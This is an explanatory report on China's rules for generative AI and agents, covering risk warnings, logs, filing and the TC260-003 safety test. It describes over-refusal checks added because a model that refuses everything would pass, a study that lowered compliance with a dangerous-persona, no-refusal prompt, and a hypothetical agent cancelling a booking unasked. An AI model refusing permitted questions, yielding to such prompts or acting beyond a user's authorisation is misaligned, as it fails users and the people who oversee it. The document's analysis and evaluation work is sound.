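# Risk warnings, traceability and human oversight in China's generative AI rules, and their extension to agents

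## What the three requirements are and who makes the rules

China regulates artificial intelligence through older laws on networks and data and narrower rules on particular technologies, rather than through a single AI law. One of those technologies is generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Three requirements recur in the rules on generative AI. Companies that offer it must warn users about its risks, keep records that let someone trace an output back to its source, and make sure people can intervene. Regulators wrote most of these rules for systems that answer questions, but since 2026 they have been extending them to agents, AI systems that also carry out tasks.

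Suppose a traveller asks an airline's chatbot whether she can get her money back, and the chatbot describes a refund policy that does not exist. She still has her ticket, and an on-screen warning to check the answer might keep her from acting on it. If she instead asks an agent with access to her account, and it cancels the booking, the warning no longer helps her. She needed the agent to ask before cancelling. Failing that, she needs a record of what she asked for and what the agent did, and someone at the airline who can undo the cancellation.

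The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content and generative AI, treats agents as a separate problem. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The government also wants agents to be widely used, and the same official cited its target for new-generation devices, agents and similar applications to pass 70% adoption by 2027.

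### Agents, providers and records

On 8 May 2026, the CAC and two other bodies issued a policy document on agents (the agent Opinions), which set out the official definition. In the bilingual text from Sinocism, a newsletter on China, an agent (*zhinengti*, 智能体) is an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously. The definition names no technology, so an agent need not be built on a large language model. In October 2025, DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), a guide to Chinese terms for agentic AI, still described specific regulation as "nascent".

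"Provider" has a firmer basis in law. The 2023 measures on generative AI define it as any organisation or individual that uses the technology to offer generative AI services, including through a programming interface, according to the translation in *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. The airline and the company whose model it rents may therefore both be providers. Most duties fall on the company that offers the service to the public, in this case the airline.

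Traceability is the ability to follow an output or an action back to the system, the provider and the user behind it. For a picture, a mark inside the file can provide much of this information. When an agent cancels a booking, there is no such file, so tracing the action depends on logs, the stored records of who used a system, when, and what it did. A useful log for an agent would also show which permission the agent relied on and which other company's system received the instruction. Item 7 of the agent Opinions only calls for work to "explore" blockchain and related tools that would make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable in key scenarios, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

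### Warnings to users and warnings from the state

The phrase "risk warning" has two meanings. One is a user notice, which a provider shows to the people using its service. According to DLA Piper, the 2026 measures on AI companions (services that simulate a personality and interact with users emotionally) require providers to warn users against excessive use. In China's first case on AI hallucination, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that providers should clearly inform users of the limits of AI-generated content, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

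The agent Opinions deal mainly with official alerts, which are warnings a state body issues to companies or the public, and with the systems for producing them. Item 9 provides for information-sharing, early warning and timely risk alerts in the supply chain, meaning the models, interfaces and add-on tools from which a company assembles an agent. Item 10 adds routine risk identification and early warning for the ways people use agents. Neither item requires a company to show warnings to its customers. The Geopolitechs commentary lists "risk warnings" among the document's themes, beside traceability and human oversight, and readers could mistake the term for on-screen notices. Item 6 comes closer to requiring such notices, since it gives users a right to know about the actions an agent takes on its own.

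A provider that leaves out a required user notice has broken a rule. An official alert creates no duty by itself, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about the flaw.

### Four kinds of human oversight

"Human oversight" is an even looser term. Chinese texts contain at least four arrangements that fit it, and these involve different people at different points.

Content moderation is the most familiar kind of human oversight. In July 2026 the CAC (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026) published a draft revision of the general rules on internet information services. Article 12 would have companies manage and train their staff, especially those who review content for information security. Article 26 would have them use manual re-checking, alongside monitoring for abnormal data, against fake accounts, false clicks and rigged rankings. Article 27 would require them to stop the transmission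 of any prohibited material they find, keep records and report it. These moderators look at what people publish, so they would not see the traveller's booking disappear.

Human takeover means that a person replaces the AI in a conversation or task already under way, for example when a user of an AI companion is in crisis. Legal 500 reports that the companion measures require providers to identify users in extreme distress, respond with supportive content, guide them towards help and, where necessary, reach an emergency contact. Software could do all of this, so a duty to intervene is weaker than a duty to have a person take over. Item 10 of the agent Opinions aims for stronger joint review by people and machines to intercept and block harmful behaviour, but it does not specify when a person has to act.

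The person overseeing an agent can also be its user. Item 6 distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make alone. The user keeps the final say over the agent's autonomous actions, and the agent may not exceed what the user has authorised. Item 6 does not assign specific decisions to these groups, so it leaves open whether, for example, an agent needs new approval each time it cancels a ticket or can rely on a general permission given three months earlier.

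Expert review comes earliest, before a project proceeds. The draft version of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* told companies, universities and other developers to set up an ethics review committee or outsource the job. Under the final measures of 2026, according to Legal 500, three categories of project must also go to outside experts:

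- human-machine systems with a strong influence on behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or influence social values
- highly autonomous decision systems in settings that carry risks to safety or health

An agent that books flights probably falls outside all three. An agent that adjusts a patient's medication probably does not.

None of these arrangements can replace another. An airline with a hundred moderators and flawless ethics records could still run an agent that cancels bookings without asking.

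### The bodies that write the rules

The CAC has led the drafting of most AI-specific rules, and it runs the filing system that providers use to register algorithms and models. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry, regulates telecoms and licenses devices that connect to the network. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, supports AI infrastructure. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, writes most of the technical documents on AI safety.

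Article 4 of the CAC's July draft would give the CAC enforcement over online content, the telecoms regulator control of market access, and the police responsibility for crime on networks. An agent that runs on a phone and spends money spans more than one of these areas. That may be why the agent Opinions have three joint issuers, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) names as the CAC, the planning commission and MIIT.

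### What binds a company and what does not

Legal 500 calls the agent Opinions a policy document and adds that China has no dedicated rules on agents yet. The wording of the Opinions supports this description, since many of their items are about studying, exploring or encouraging something. Many accounts, however, treat every official Chinese text on AI as law, and even DLA Piper lists the Opinions with binding measures under the heading "Law / proposed law".

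Statutes passed by the national legislature rank highest, and the main one here is the Cybersecurity Law. An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 added an article on AI. That article commits the state to supporting and supervising the technology but sets no detailed duties for companies. Companies that break the law's operative provisions risk fines, and DLA Piper says the authorities' other powers include warnings, suspension of services or licences, blocking and blacklisting.

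Administrative regulations rank between statutes and departmental measures. The general rules on internet information services, in force since 2000, are administrative regulations, according to the state broadcaster's news report *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (央视新闻, 2026). The July draft would revise these rules and let the authorities bar serious offenders from the business.

Ministries and agencies issue departmental measures, of which the 2023 measures on generative AI are the standard example. These measures bind companies, but the penalties rest on the wider laws above them. In April 2026 the CAC opened a nationwide campaign against violations that included failing to file and failing to label AI-generated content. Companies also adjust before regulators inspect them. Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that ByteDance's Doubao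 and Alibaba's Qwen had both announced they would shut down personalised agents on 15 July 2026, the day the companion measures took effect. The new measures may be only part of the reason, since Doubao cited "product adjustment" and an outside observer mentioned limited commercial prospects.

Policy opinions, such as the agent Opinions, set the direction of government work, and a company can't be fined for breaching one. But a company that ignores them risks building a product that later rules forbid. Item 11 of the agent Opinions already includes plans for filing, testing and recalls for agents in sensitive sectors, and the State Council, China's cabinet, has put comprehensive AI legislation in its 2026 work plan.

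The prefix of a national standard shows whether it is mandatory. GB marks a mandatory standard, such as GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content. It binds providers just as the labelling measures do, and providers that ignore it risk the same enforcement. GB/T marks a recommended standard, such as GB/T 45654-2025 on the basic security of generative AI services. Recommended standards have no legal force of their own, but regulators refer to them when judging compliance, and GB/T 45654-2025 includes guidance on filing. A provider that disregards it is likely to have trouble registering its service.

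GB/Z marks a technical guidance document, which is also voluntary. The GB/Z 185-2026 series on connecting agents has this grade, so Legal 500 goes too far in concluding that companies "must" now build in permission management, behaviour auditing and decision tracing. But a voluntary text gains force when a regulator ties a licence to it. In November 2026 MIIT issued a notice on phones and other devices with preinstalled agents. The Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 reports in *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) that makers must verify during the tests for a network-access licence that the agent and device work together. The agents should also carry a unique identity code, with the GB/Z 185-2026 series as a reference.

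A practice guide is TC260's advice to organisations on how to meet their legal duties. The recommendations in its July 2026 guidance on agents include choosing products with audit logs and deciding in advance which high-risk operations need confirmation. Ignoring the guidance breaks no rule, but it can create legal risk indirectly. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to software AI. Harm alone does not make a provider liable, but the provider's duty of care rises with the software's autonomy. An airline whose agent cancelled a ticket unasked would presumably struggle to show that it took care if published guidance had recommended a confirmation step.

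Industry pacts have no official force. Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched one on agents in November 2026, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. A signatory that breaks the pact mainly risks damage to its reputation.

### Timeline

The date for a binding rule is the day it took effect, unless the entry gives a date of issue. The date for everything else is the publication date.

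- 2000: general measures on internet information services (administrative regulation)
- June 2017: Cybersecurity Law (statute)
- 1 March 2022: provisions on recommendation algorithms (departmental measures)
- 10 January 2023: provisions on deep synthesis, which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media (departmental measures)
- 15 August 2023: interim measures on generative AI (departmental measures)
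- 2025: GB/T 45654-2025 on the security of generative AI services (recommended standard)
- 1 September 2025: labelling measures (departmental measures) and GB 45438-2025 (mandatory standard)
- 1 January 2026: amendment to the Cybersecurity Law (statute)
- 3 April 2026: trial measures on AI ethics review (departmental measures; DLA Piper's date of issue, though Legal 500 has them in force from March)
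- 8 May 2026: agent Opinions (policy)
- June 2026: GB/Z 185-2026 on connecting agents (technical guidance), the subject of a 26 June report by Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*
- 3 July 2026: draft revision of the general measures on internet information services (draft, no legal force)
- 15 July 2026: interim measures on AI companions (departmental measures)
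- July 2026: TC260 guidance on deploying and using agents (practice guide)
- 14 September 2026: AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (guidance), which the government issued in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)
- By late October 2026: Supreme People's Court Opinion on AI (judicial guidance)
- 4 November 2026: self-discipline pact on agents (voluntary)
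- 6 November 2026: MIIT notice on devices with preinstalled agents (ministry notice, with force through device licensing)

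## Log retention, algorithm filing and content moderation before 2023

All three requirements now apply to chatbots, but Chinese regulators first developed them for websites, social networks and video apps, mainly to control what people posted and to identify who had posted it. The last of these early rules, on synthetic media, dates from 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

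### Logs, real names and unlawful content

Since June 2017 the Cybersecurity Law has applied to "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides a network service, including an airline with a booking site. Article 23 requires operators to record the state of their networks and any security incidents, and to keep the relevant logs for at least six months, according to a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The article is meant to keep out intruders and prevent leaks, and it also requires virus protection, backups and encryption. It doesn't specify what else a log should contain. An airline could probably comply with logs showing that its servers ran normally, even if its chatbot was giving customers made-up refund policies at the time.

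Article 26 requires companies that provide internet or phone access, domain names, messaging or publishing services to ask for users' real identities and refuse service to anyone who won't give one. Under Article 49, an operator that discovers prohibited material in what its users publish must stop its transmission, delete it or take similar steps, prevent it from spreading, keep records and report it to the authorities. Article 30 also requires operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies. Together these articles let an investigator trace a post to an account and the account to a person, which was the original form of traceability.

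The law also contains both kinds of risk warning. A company that finds a security flaw in its product must fix it, inform users and report it (Article 24), and provincial authorities issue public warnings when the risk of a cybersecurity incident rises (Article 56). A chatbot that works as designed but misstates the refund policy would probably trigger neither. The law requires almost no human oversight. Operators must name people responsible for cybersecurity and handle complaints, but nobody has to check an automated system's decisions.

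The October 2025 amendment, in force since January 2026, raised the numbers of these articles by two, so older guides list the log duty as Article 21, the real-name rule as Article 24 and the content duty as Article 47. It also added an article on AI, Article 20, which covers research, training data, computing power, ethical norms and risk monitoring. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI, describes the new article as a policy signal because it is in the chapter on state support.

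The higher fines matter more in practice. Before 2026, an ordinary operator that neglected its security duties, including log-keeping, could be fined at most 100,000 yuan, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The maximum is now 2 million yuan (about US$286,000), or 10 million yuan for operators of critical infrastructure. The managers responsible can be fined separately.

| Duty | Basic fine | If the operator refuses to correct the fault, or the case is more serious | After the gravest consequences |
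|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs (Article 23) | 10,000–50,000 yuan | 50,000–500,000 yuan | 500,000–2 million yuan; up to 10 million if critical infrastructure loses its main functions |
| Check identities (Article 26) | none, only an order to correct | 50,000–500,000 yuan | no higher band |
| Stop, record and report prohibited content (Article 49) | 50,000–500,000 yuan | 500,000–2 million yuan | 2–10 million yuan |

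Failures over content carry heavier penalties than failures to keep security logs. A company that keeps no record of a prohibited post risks a 2 million yuan fine if it refuses to correct the fault, and regulators can also close its website. Losing security logs carries the same fine only after an event such as a large-scale data leak. Fang Yu, in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, a commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, calls the law the main legal basis for lower-level rules on content and notes that the amendment increased platforms' liability for policing it. Harm to an individual customer doesn't affect these penalties, and Article 75 leaves it to civil law.

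### The "public opinion" test

Some duties apply only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase that comes from the regulation of news. The CAC's 2017 rules on online comments described the platforms they covered in similar words, and required them to verify commenters' identities and review comments on news before publishing them. The agency's rules on new technology in online news, in force from December 2017, graded security assessments by the same two qualities. In November 2018 the CAC extended the assessments to online services in general.

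Under the 2018 rules, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), a service meets the test if it runs a forum, blog, chat room, messaging group, public account, short-video or streaming channel, mini-app or something similar. Any other service meets it if it gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could incite people to take a particular action. A company can therefore meet the test with few users and no unlawful posts. According to China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, the government wanted controls on any service that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action.

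A company that meets the test must assess its own security, or pay a specialist to do it, and send the report to the local cyberspace office and the police. The report is due before the company launches a service or adds a relevant function, and within 30 working days if the user base grows sharply, unlawful content spreads, or officials send a written demand for an assessment. Officials review the report on paper and may inspect the company. If they see a major risk to national security or public order, provincial authorities bring in experts.

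The assessment also specifies what a log should contain, which the Cybersecurity Law does not. Companies have to evaluate how they store each user's account, times and types of use, source and destination network addresses, device characteristics and posts. They must also evaluate their identity checks, content-review staff and arrangements for helping the police. For the traveller's cancelled booking, such a log would show that her account was active at a certain minute from a certain phone. It might list a cancellation under "type of use", but it wouldn't need to show whether she or the agent had decided to cancel.

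Regulators apply the test broadly, although it fits a customer-service chatbot poorly because the chatbot talks to one person at a time and doesn't give users an audience. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that filing in practice covers all public-facing AI services in China, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users. The test still triggers filing under the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), according to which 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by 31 October 2026.

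### What companies file, and where people intervene

The provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, used the same test to decide who must register an algorithm. Their definition, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), covers personalised feeds, rankings and search filters, as well as algorithms that generate content, dispatch work or make decisions.

A provider whose service meets the test has ten working days from launch to file. It submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it plans to publish. It has ten working days to report a change, and twenty to cancel the filing after closing the service. The authorities have thirty working days to accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish the entry, or to refuse an incomplete one and explain why. The provider then displays the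 number on its site or app, with a link to the published information. The authorities can warn a provider that fails to file and order it to correct the failure. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend updates to its service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

Formally, this is a notification system, since the company files after launch and officials check whether the documents are complete. Pi and colleagues nevertheless describe it as pre-market approval and call deployment without a filing number illegal. Their description doesn't fit Article 24, which gives companies ten days after launch to file, but it is close to what companies experience. Some app stores have removed apps that didn't comply and now require a filing number for new ones. The security assessment, unlike the filing, is due before launch. Providers of large models also go through consultations and testing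 with local CAC offices, a step for which the study found no explicit legal basis.

Article 11 requires providers to have mechanisms for manual intervention on front pages, trending searches, ranked lists and pop-up windows, so that these show material in line with "mainstream value orientations". The purpose is not to protect users from errors. An editor who moves an approved story up the trending list is carrying out this duty. Article 14, however, forbids providers to use algorithms to manipulate such lists in order to influence public opinion.

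Providers must tell users clearly about the recommendation service and publish its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms. Users can switch off the recommendations or delete the tags they are based on. Under Article 17, a provider whose algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests must also give an explanation and bear any legal liability. The explanation would help the traveller more than the other provisions, because it doesn't depend on anyone having published anything, but she would get it after losing the booking.

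### Synthetic media

The deep synthesis provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. According to the English text in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), they apply to technology that generates or edits text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and their examples include question-and-answer dialogue. Chatbots were therefore regulated before the generative AI measures existed. In April 2026 the law firm Han Kun still listed the deep synthesis provisions, together with the 2022 provisions, among the current rules in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

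The content duty in the Cybersecurity Law covers what users publish, while Article 10 of the deep synthesis provisions also covers what they type in private. Providers must review both the data users enter and the results the system generates, using "technical measures or manual methods", so they may leave the whole review to software. They must also store network logs and maintain a database of features for recognising unlawful or harmful material. When they find such material, they must deal with it, keep records, report it and act against the user. The measures against users range from a warning, which here is a penalty rather than a notice about risks, to closing the account.

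Article 16 requires providers to add marks that don't interfere with use of the content, and to store log information. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label on output that could confuse or mislead the public, such as simulated conversation, cloned voices, swapped faces or realistic virtual scenes. For other content, providers only have to offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove, alter or hide the marks. The 2025 labelling measures developed the marks in Articles 16 and 17 into implicit and explicit labels respectively.

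The provisions also cover "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind a service. If the airline rents the model for its chatbot, the model's developer is a technical supporter and has its own filing duties. The filing follows the 2022 procedure and uses the same "public opinion" test, according to the translation in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. Article 13 requires app stores to check services' assessments and filings, which gives the stores a stronger legal basis for demanding a filing number.

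### The register and its uses

The CAC began publishing completed filings in August 2022. The early batches were small, and growth accelerated in mid-2023, almost entirely because of generative AI. By November 2025 the register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 entities, according to Pi and colleagues. Generative AI services made up 67.3% of the entries, and technical support for generative AI another 20%. About three-quarters of the entities had filed a single algorithm. Tencent had filed the most, 33, ahead of ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19.

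The total number of algorithm filings is an imperfect measure of how much AI companies were launching, because some local governments pay for filings. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. The total is also not comparable with the CAC's figure of 1,245, which counts filings under the 2023 generative AI measures. Those filings go through a separate process that examines the model as well as the service.

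Regulators receive far more than they publish. A filing includes identity papers for the person responsible for the algorithm, monthly user numbers, the path through the app to each algorithmic function, and a self-assessment on a template specific to the algorithm type. The template for recommendation systems focuses on bias, manipulation and user autonomy, while the generative AI template focuses on national security, misinformation and harmful outputs. Regulators publish the names of the algorithm, company and product, the algorithm's category and purpose, and the filing number.

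When Pi and colleagues did their study, people had to download these entries in batches as Word files and couldn't search them. On 9 November 2026, the CAC opened a single filing system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain, and announced it in a notice that day. People can now search by company, filing name or number, according to the technology news site IT之家. In its notice, the CAC promised easier searches but didn't mention fuller entries.

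The British register in the study has almost the opposite design. It covers algorithmic tools in central government and some other public bodies, and held roughly eighty records by 2025. Its entries are much fuller, but no regulator reviews them and departments face no penalty for failing to register. One entry describes a police tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse and lists 46 risk factors. The police promised to add an impact assessment before deploying the tool. By 2025 they had put the tool on hold, but had neither added the assessment nor updated the entry.

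Pi and colleagues argue from this comparison that a register can be useful even if it gives the public little information. The Chinese register gives officials control over market access and a structure they can add new duties to. Outsiders can also use its sparse entries to follow the industry. DeepSeek, for instance, first appeared in it in June 2024, seven months before launching the model that made it famous.

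It is unknown how closely officials check the filings. Pi and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could not observe verification, and they are unsure whether the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. A filing number shows that officials accepted a company's papers, which is weaker evidence than a test of the system.

### A provider, a user and a piece of content

Most of these rules assume a provider whose name is on file, a user with a verified identity, and content that passes between them. This design suits defamatory posts and faked videos because the content itself does the harm. A moderator can therefore review it, delete it and keep a record, and the logs show who posted it.

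The rules on dispatch algorithms are a partial exception to this focus on content. The 2022 provisions require platforms that assign work to protect workers' pay and rest, which depend on the algorithm's decisions. But they regulate how the platform sets up its algorithm and don't require a record of the reasons for each decision.

The traveller's request and her agent's reply are both lawful, so a content filter has no reason to block either. If the agent comes from a company other than the airline and logs in with her credentials, the airline's records show a verified customer cancelling her own ticket. The agent's provider may know what she asked for, how the agent interpreted it and whether it checked with her first. But the six-month log duty doesn't clearly require the provider to keep any of that, and none of these rules requires the airline and the provider to match their records.

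## The 2023 generative AI measures and the tests for filing a model

The older rules required companies to police content that users wrote. A chatbot's content comes from the company's own system, so the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) hold the provider responsible as the producer of the content (Article 9). If an airline's chatbot writes something unlawful, the airline is in roughly the same position as if its staff had written it.

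The CAC and six other bodies issued the Measures in July 2023, three months after the first draft, and they took effect on 15 August. Han Kun reports that a leading app store had already removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July, telling developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China.

### What the Measures require

The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. An airline could therefore give a model to its own refunds staff without taking on any of the duties below, even if the staff used it to cancel customers' bookings. The airline would still have to keep the logs required by the Cybersecurity Law.

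Article 10 contains the main duty to inform users. A provider must publish who its service is for and which occasions and purposes it suits. It must also guide users towards a "scientific understanding" and lawful use of the technology, and keep minors from relying on it too much. The article does not require a warning that a particular answer may be wrong. The airline could probably comply by publishing a page that says its chatbot answers general travel questions, even though the traveller might never open it.

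Article 11 of the Measures protects usage records in ways that can limit traceability. Providers must keep users' inputs and usage records confidential. They may not collect unnecessary personal information, illegally retain records that identify a user, or illegally pass them on. Because the ban on retention covers only illegal retention, providers can still keep logs that other laws require, but the Measures set no retention period of their own and don't list what a usage record should contain. Individuals can ask to see, copy, correct or delete their personal information. The traveller could use this right to get a copy of what she typed, if the airline had kept it.

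Article 14 sets different duties for illegal content and illegal use. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (by further training, for instance) and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers a user using the service illegally must warn the user, limit functions, or suspend or end the service, and then store the relevant records and report the matter. Only the rule on illegal use explicitly requires the provider to keep records, so the requirement doesn't cover a mistake that harms a law-abiding customer. The invented refund policy might count as "fake and harmful information", which Article 4 prohibits, but Article 14 would apply only once the airline discovered it.

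A complaint is the most likely way for that to happen. Article 15 requires providers to make it easy to complain, publish a procedure with time limits, handle complaints promptly and tell users the outcome. Providers set the time limits, and Article 15 doesn't require a person to read the complaint. Users can also complain to the authorities under Article 18.

When regulators inspect a service, the provider must explain where its training data came from, what kinds of data it used, how people labelled the data and how the algorithm works (Article 19). It must also supply technical help and data. The explanation would help an inspector judge how the company built the model, but would do little to explain why a chatbot gave a particular wrong answer, such as inventing a refund policy.

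The Measures require very little human oversight. If people label training data, Article 8 requires the provider to train them and spot-check their work. No article requires anyone to check an answer before a user sees it, or to take over a conversation. Article 21 applies the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, criticise the provider publicly or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the corrections or the case is serious.

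### Model filing, algorithm filing and app registration

Article 17 requires services that meet the "public opinion" test to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 provisions. It doesn't mention a separate filing for models, but the CAC runs one and cites the Measures as its basis. Chinese companies may therefore deal with three procedures, and the word *bei'an* (filing) can refer to either the algorithm filing or the model filing.

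| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | An algorithm, under the 2022 provisions | The CAC's algorithm register | 5,822 algorithms (November 2025) |
| Model filing | A generative AI service, including its model | The local cyberspace office, then the national CAC | 1,245 services (31 October 2026) |
| App registration | An app or function that directly calls a filed model | The local cyberspace office | 955 apps or functions (31 October 2026) |

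To file a model, the provider first carries out a safety assessment or pays an outside body to do it. The law firm Zhong Lun, in *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, calls this assessment a "pivotal step" in bringing a product to market. The detailed instructions are in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. The provider marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and attaches evidence or reasons. The report on an in-house assessment needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part, though one person may sign in two of these capacities.

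The provider submits the report with its filing through the local cyberspace office, which also tests large models itself. The national regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (the CAC), completes the filing and publishes it. TC260-003 requires another in-house assessment after an important model update, but published changes to filings are rare. In September and October 2026, the CAC reported 133 new filings and one changed filing. Companies update their models often, so most updates probably never reach the public list.

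App registration is for companies that build on someone else's filed model. If the airline's chatbot directly calls a filed model through a programming interface, the airline registers the chatbot locally. Once the app is live, it must show the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. This lets a customer identify the model behind an answer, which is a modest form of traceability.

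Registration is now growing faster than filing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. There were 497 new filings and 520 new registrations in the next ten months, compared with 446 and 330 in 2025. A growing share of new services therefore depends on tests that another company's model passed.

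Regulators enforce these duties mainly by removing products. The CAC's 2026 campaign targeted missing filings, registrations and labels, as well as weak content filters and poisoned training data. Authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products by early July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter *人工智能月刊* (2026). The figures don't show how many of these products were agents, or how many had merely failed to file. Huawei also added a check of filings and labels to its app store.

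### How the test works

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. The provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad answers, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and obscenity | 8 | 50 | 400 |
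| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums come to 1,130 questions, and the provider decides how to use the other 870 in a bank of 2,000. Political content and discrimination account for three-quarters of the required questions. Accuracy accounts for 40, or 2% of the bank. These 40 cover content "grossly inconsistent" with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception, and content too unreliable to help the user. The standard associates both risks with fields such as medicine, counselling and automatic control, so the questions could easily miss a plausible but false refund policy.

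The provider then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and has people grade the answers. It repeats the test with keyword software as the grader, and again with a classification model, a program trained to sort text into categories. In each round, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, so a model can give up to 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass.

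A model that refused every question would score perfectly, so TC260 added two banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, covering the first two groups of risks. The other contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The provider draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which allows 15 errors per 300 questions in each.

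A sample of 1,000 is large enough to separate good models from bad ones. If the questions are independent, a model that gives bad answers 12% of the time would pass a single round about 3% of the time, while one that gives them 8% of the time would fail about 1% of the time. But the pass mark applies to the total score. If a provider's bank of 2,000 questions includes only the minimum 180 on individual rights and accuracy, a random sample would contain about 90 of them. A model could fail all 90 and still score 91% if it answered every other question acceptably. The refusal test wouldn't detect this because it covers other risks.

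A failed test does not automatically mean that a filing is rejected. Under TC260-003, a provider that misses a target marks the provision "does not conform" and describes what it has done and how it plans to comply. The report's overall conclusion is then that the service partially meets the requirements. TC260-003 does not require officials to reject such a report, but a provider would be taking a risk by submitting one.

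The provider writes the questions and may also draw the sample and grade the answers, so testing by the local office is an important check. TC260-003 doesn't describe how officials should carry out this testing.

An outside experiment gives some idea of how demanding the questions are. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in Chinese. Of these, 2,100 came from a benchmark by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped to draft TC260-003. The researchers wrote the other 203 about China's constitution. Three language models graded the answers, using guidance based on legal experts' corrections. On a separate set of 249 questions, their combined verdict on compliance matched the experts' majority view 98.8% of the time.

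Five of the 11 non-Chinese models reached the compliance threshold. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3% and GPT-5.1 scored 95.7%, close to the Chinese models Qwen3 (98.0%) and Kimi K2 (96.8%). Yi-34B, a Chinese model released before TC260-003 existed, scored 73.2%. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was widest on questions about the constitution and socialist core values, and narrower on commercial questions.

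When Cui and colleagues told the models to adopt a dangerous persona and forbade them to refuse, the foreign models' average compliance fell from 88.6% to 61.4%, and the Chinese models' from 97.0% to 90.6%. TC260-003 doesn't require providers to test with such prompts, so a pass on plainly worded questions is weak evidence that a model's safeguards will hold against users trying to get around them.

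### What the 2025 standard changed

TC260-003 was the basis for a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Some of the companies that must pass the test helped draft the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

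| Item | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 31 | The same 31 |
| Question banks | 2,000 on content, 500 to refuse, 500 to answer | Same sizes, but covering every language and type of output the service supports |
| Graded answers | 1,000 by people, 1,000 by keywords, 1,000 by classification model | 1,000 by people, 1,000 by software |
| Pass rate | At least 90% | At least 90% |
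| Refusals | At least 95% of the first set, at most 5% of the second | Same |
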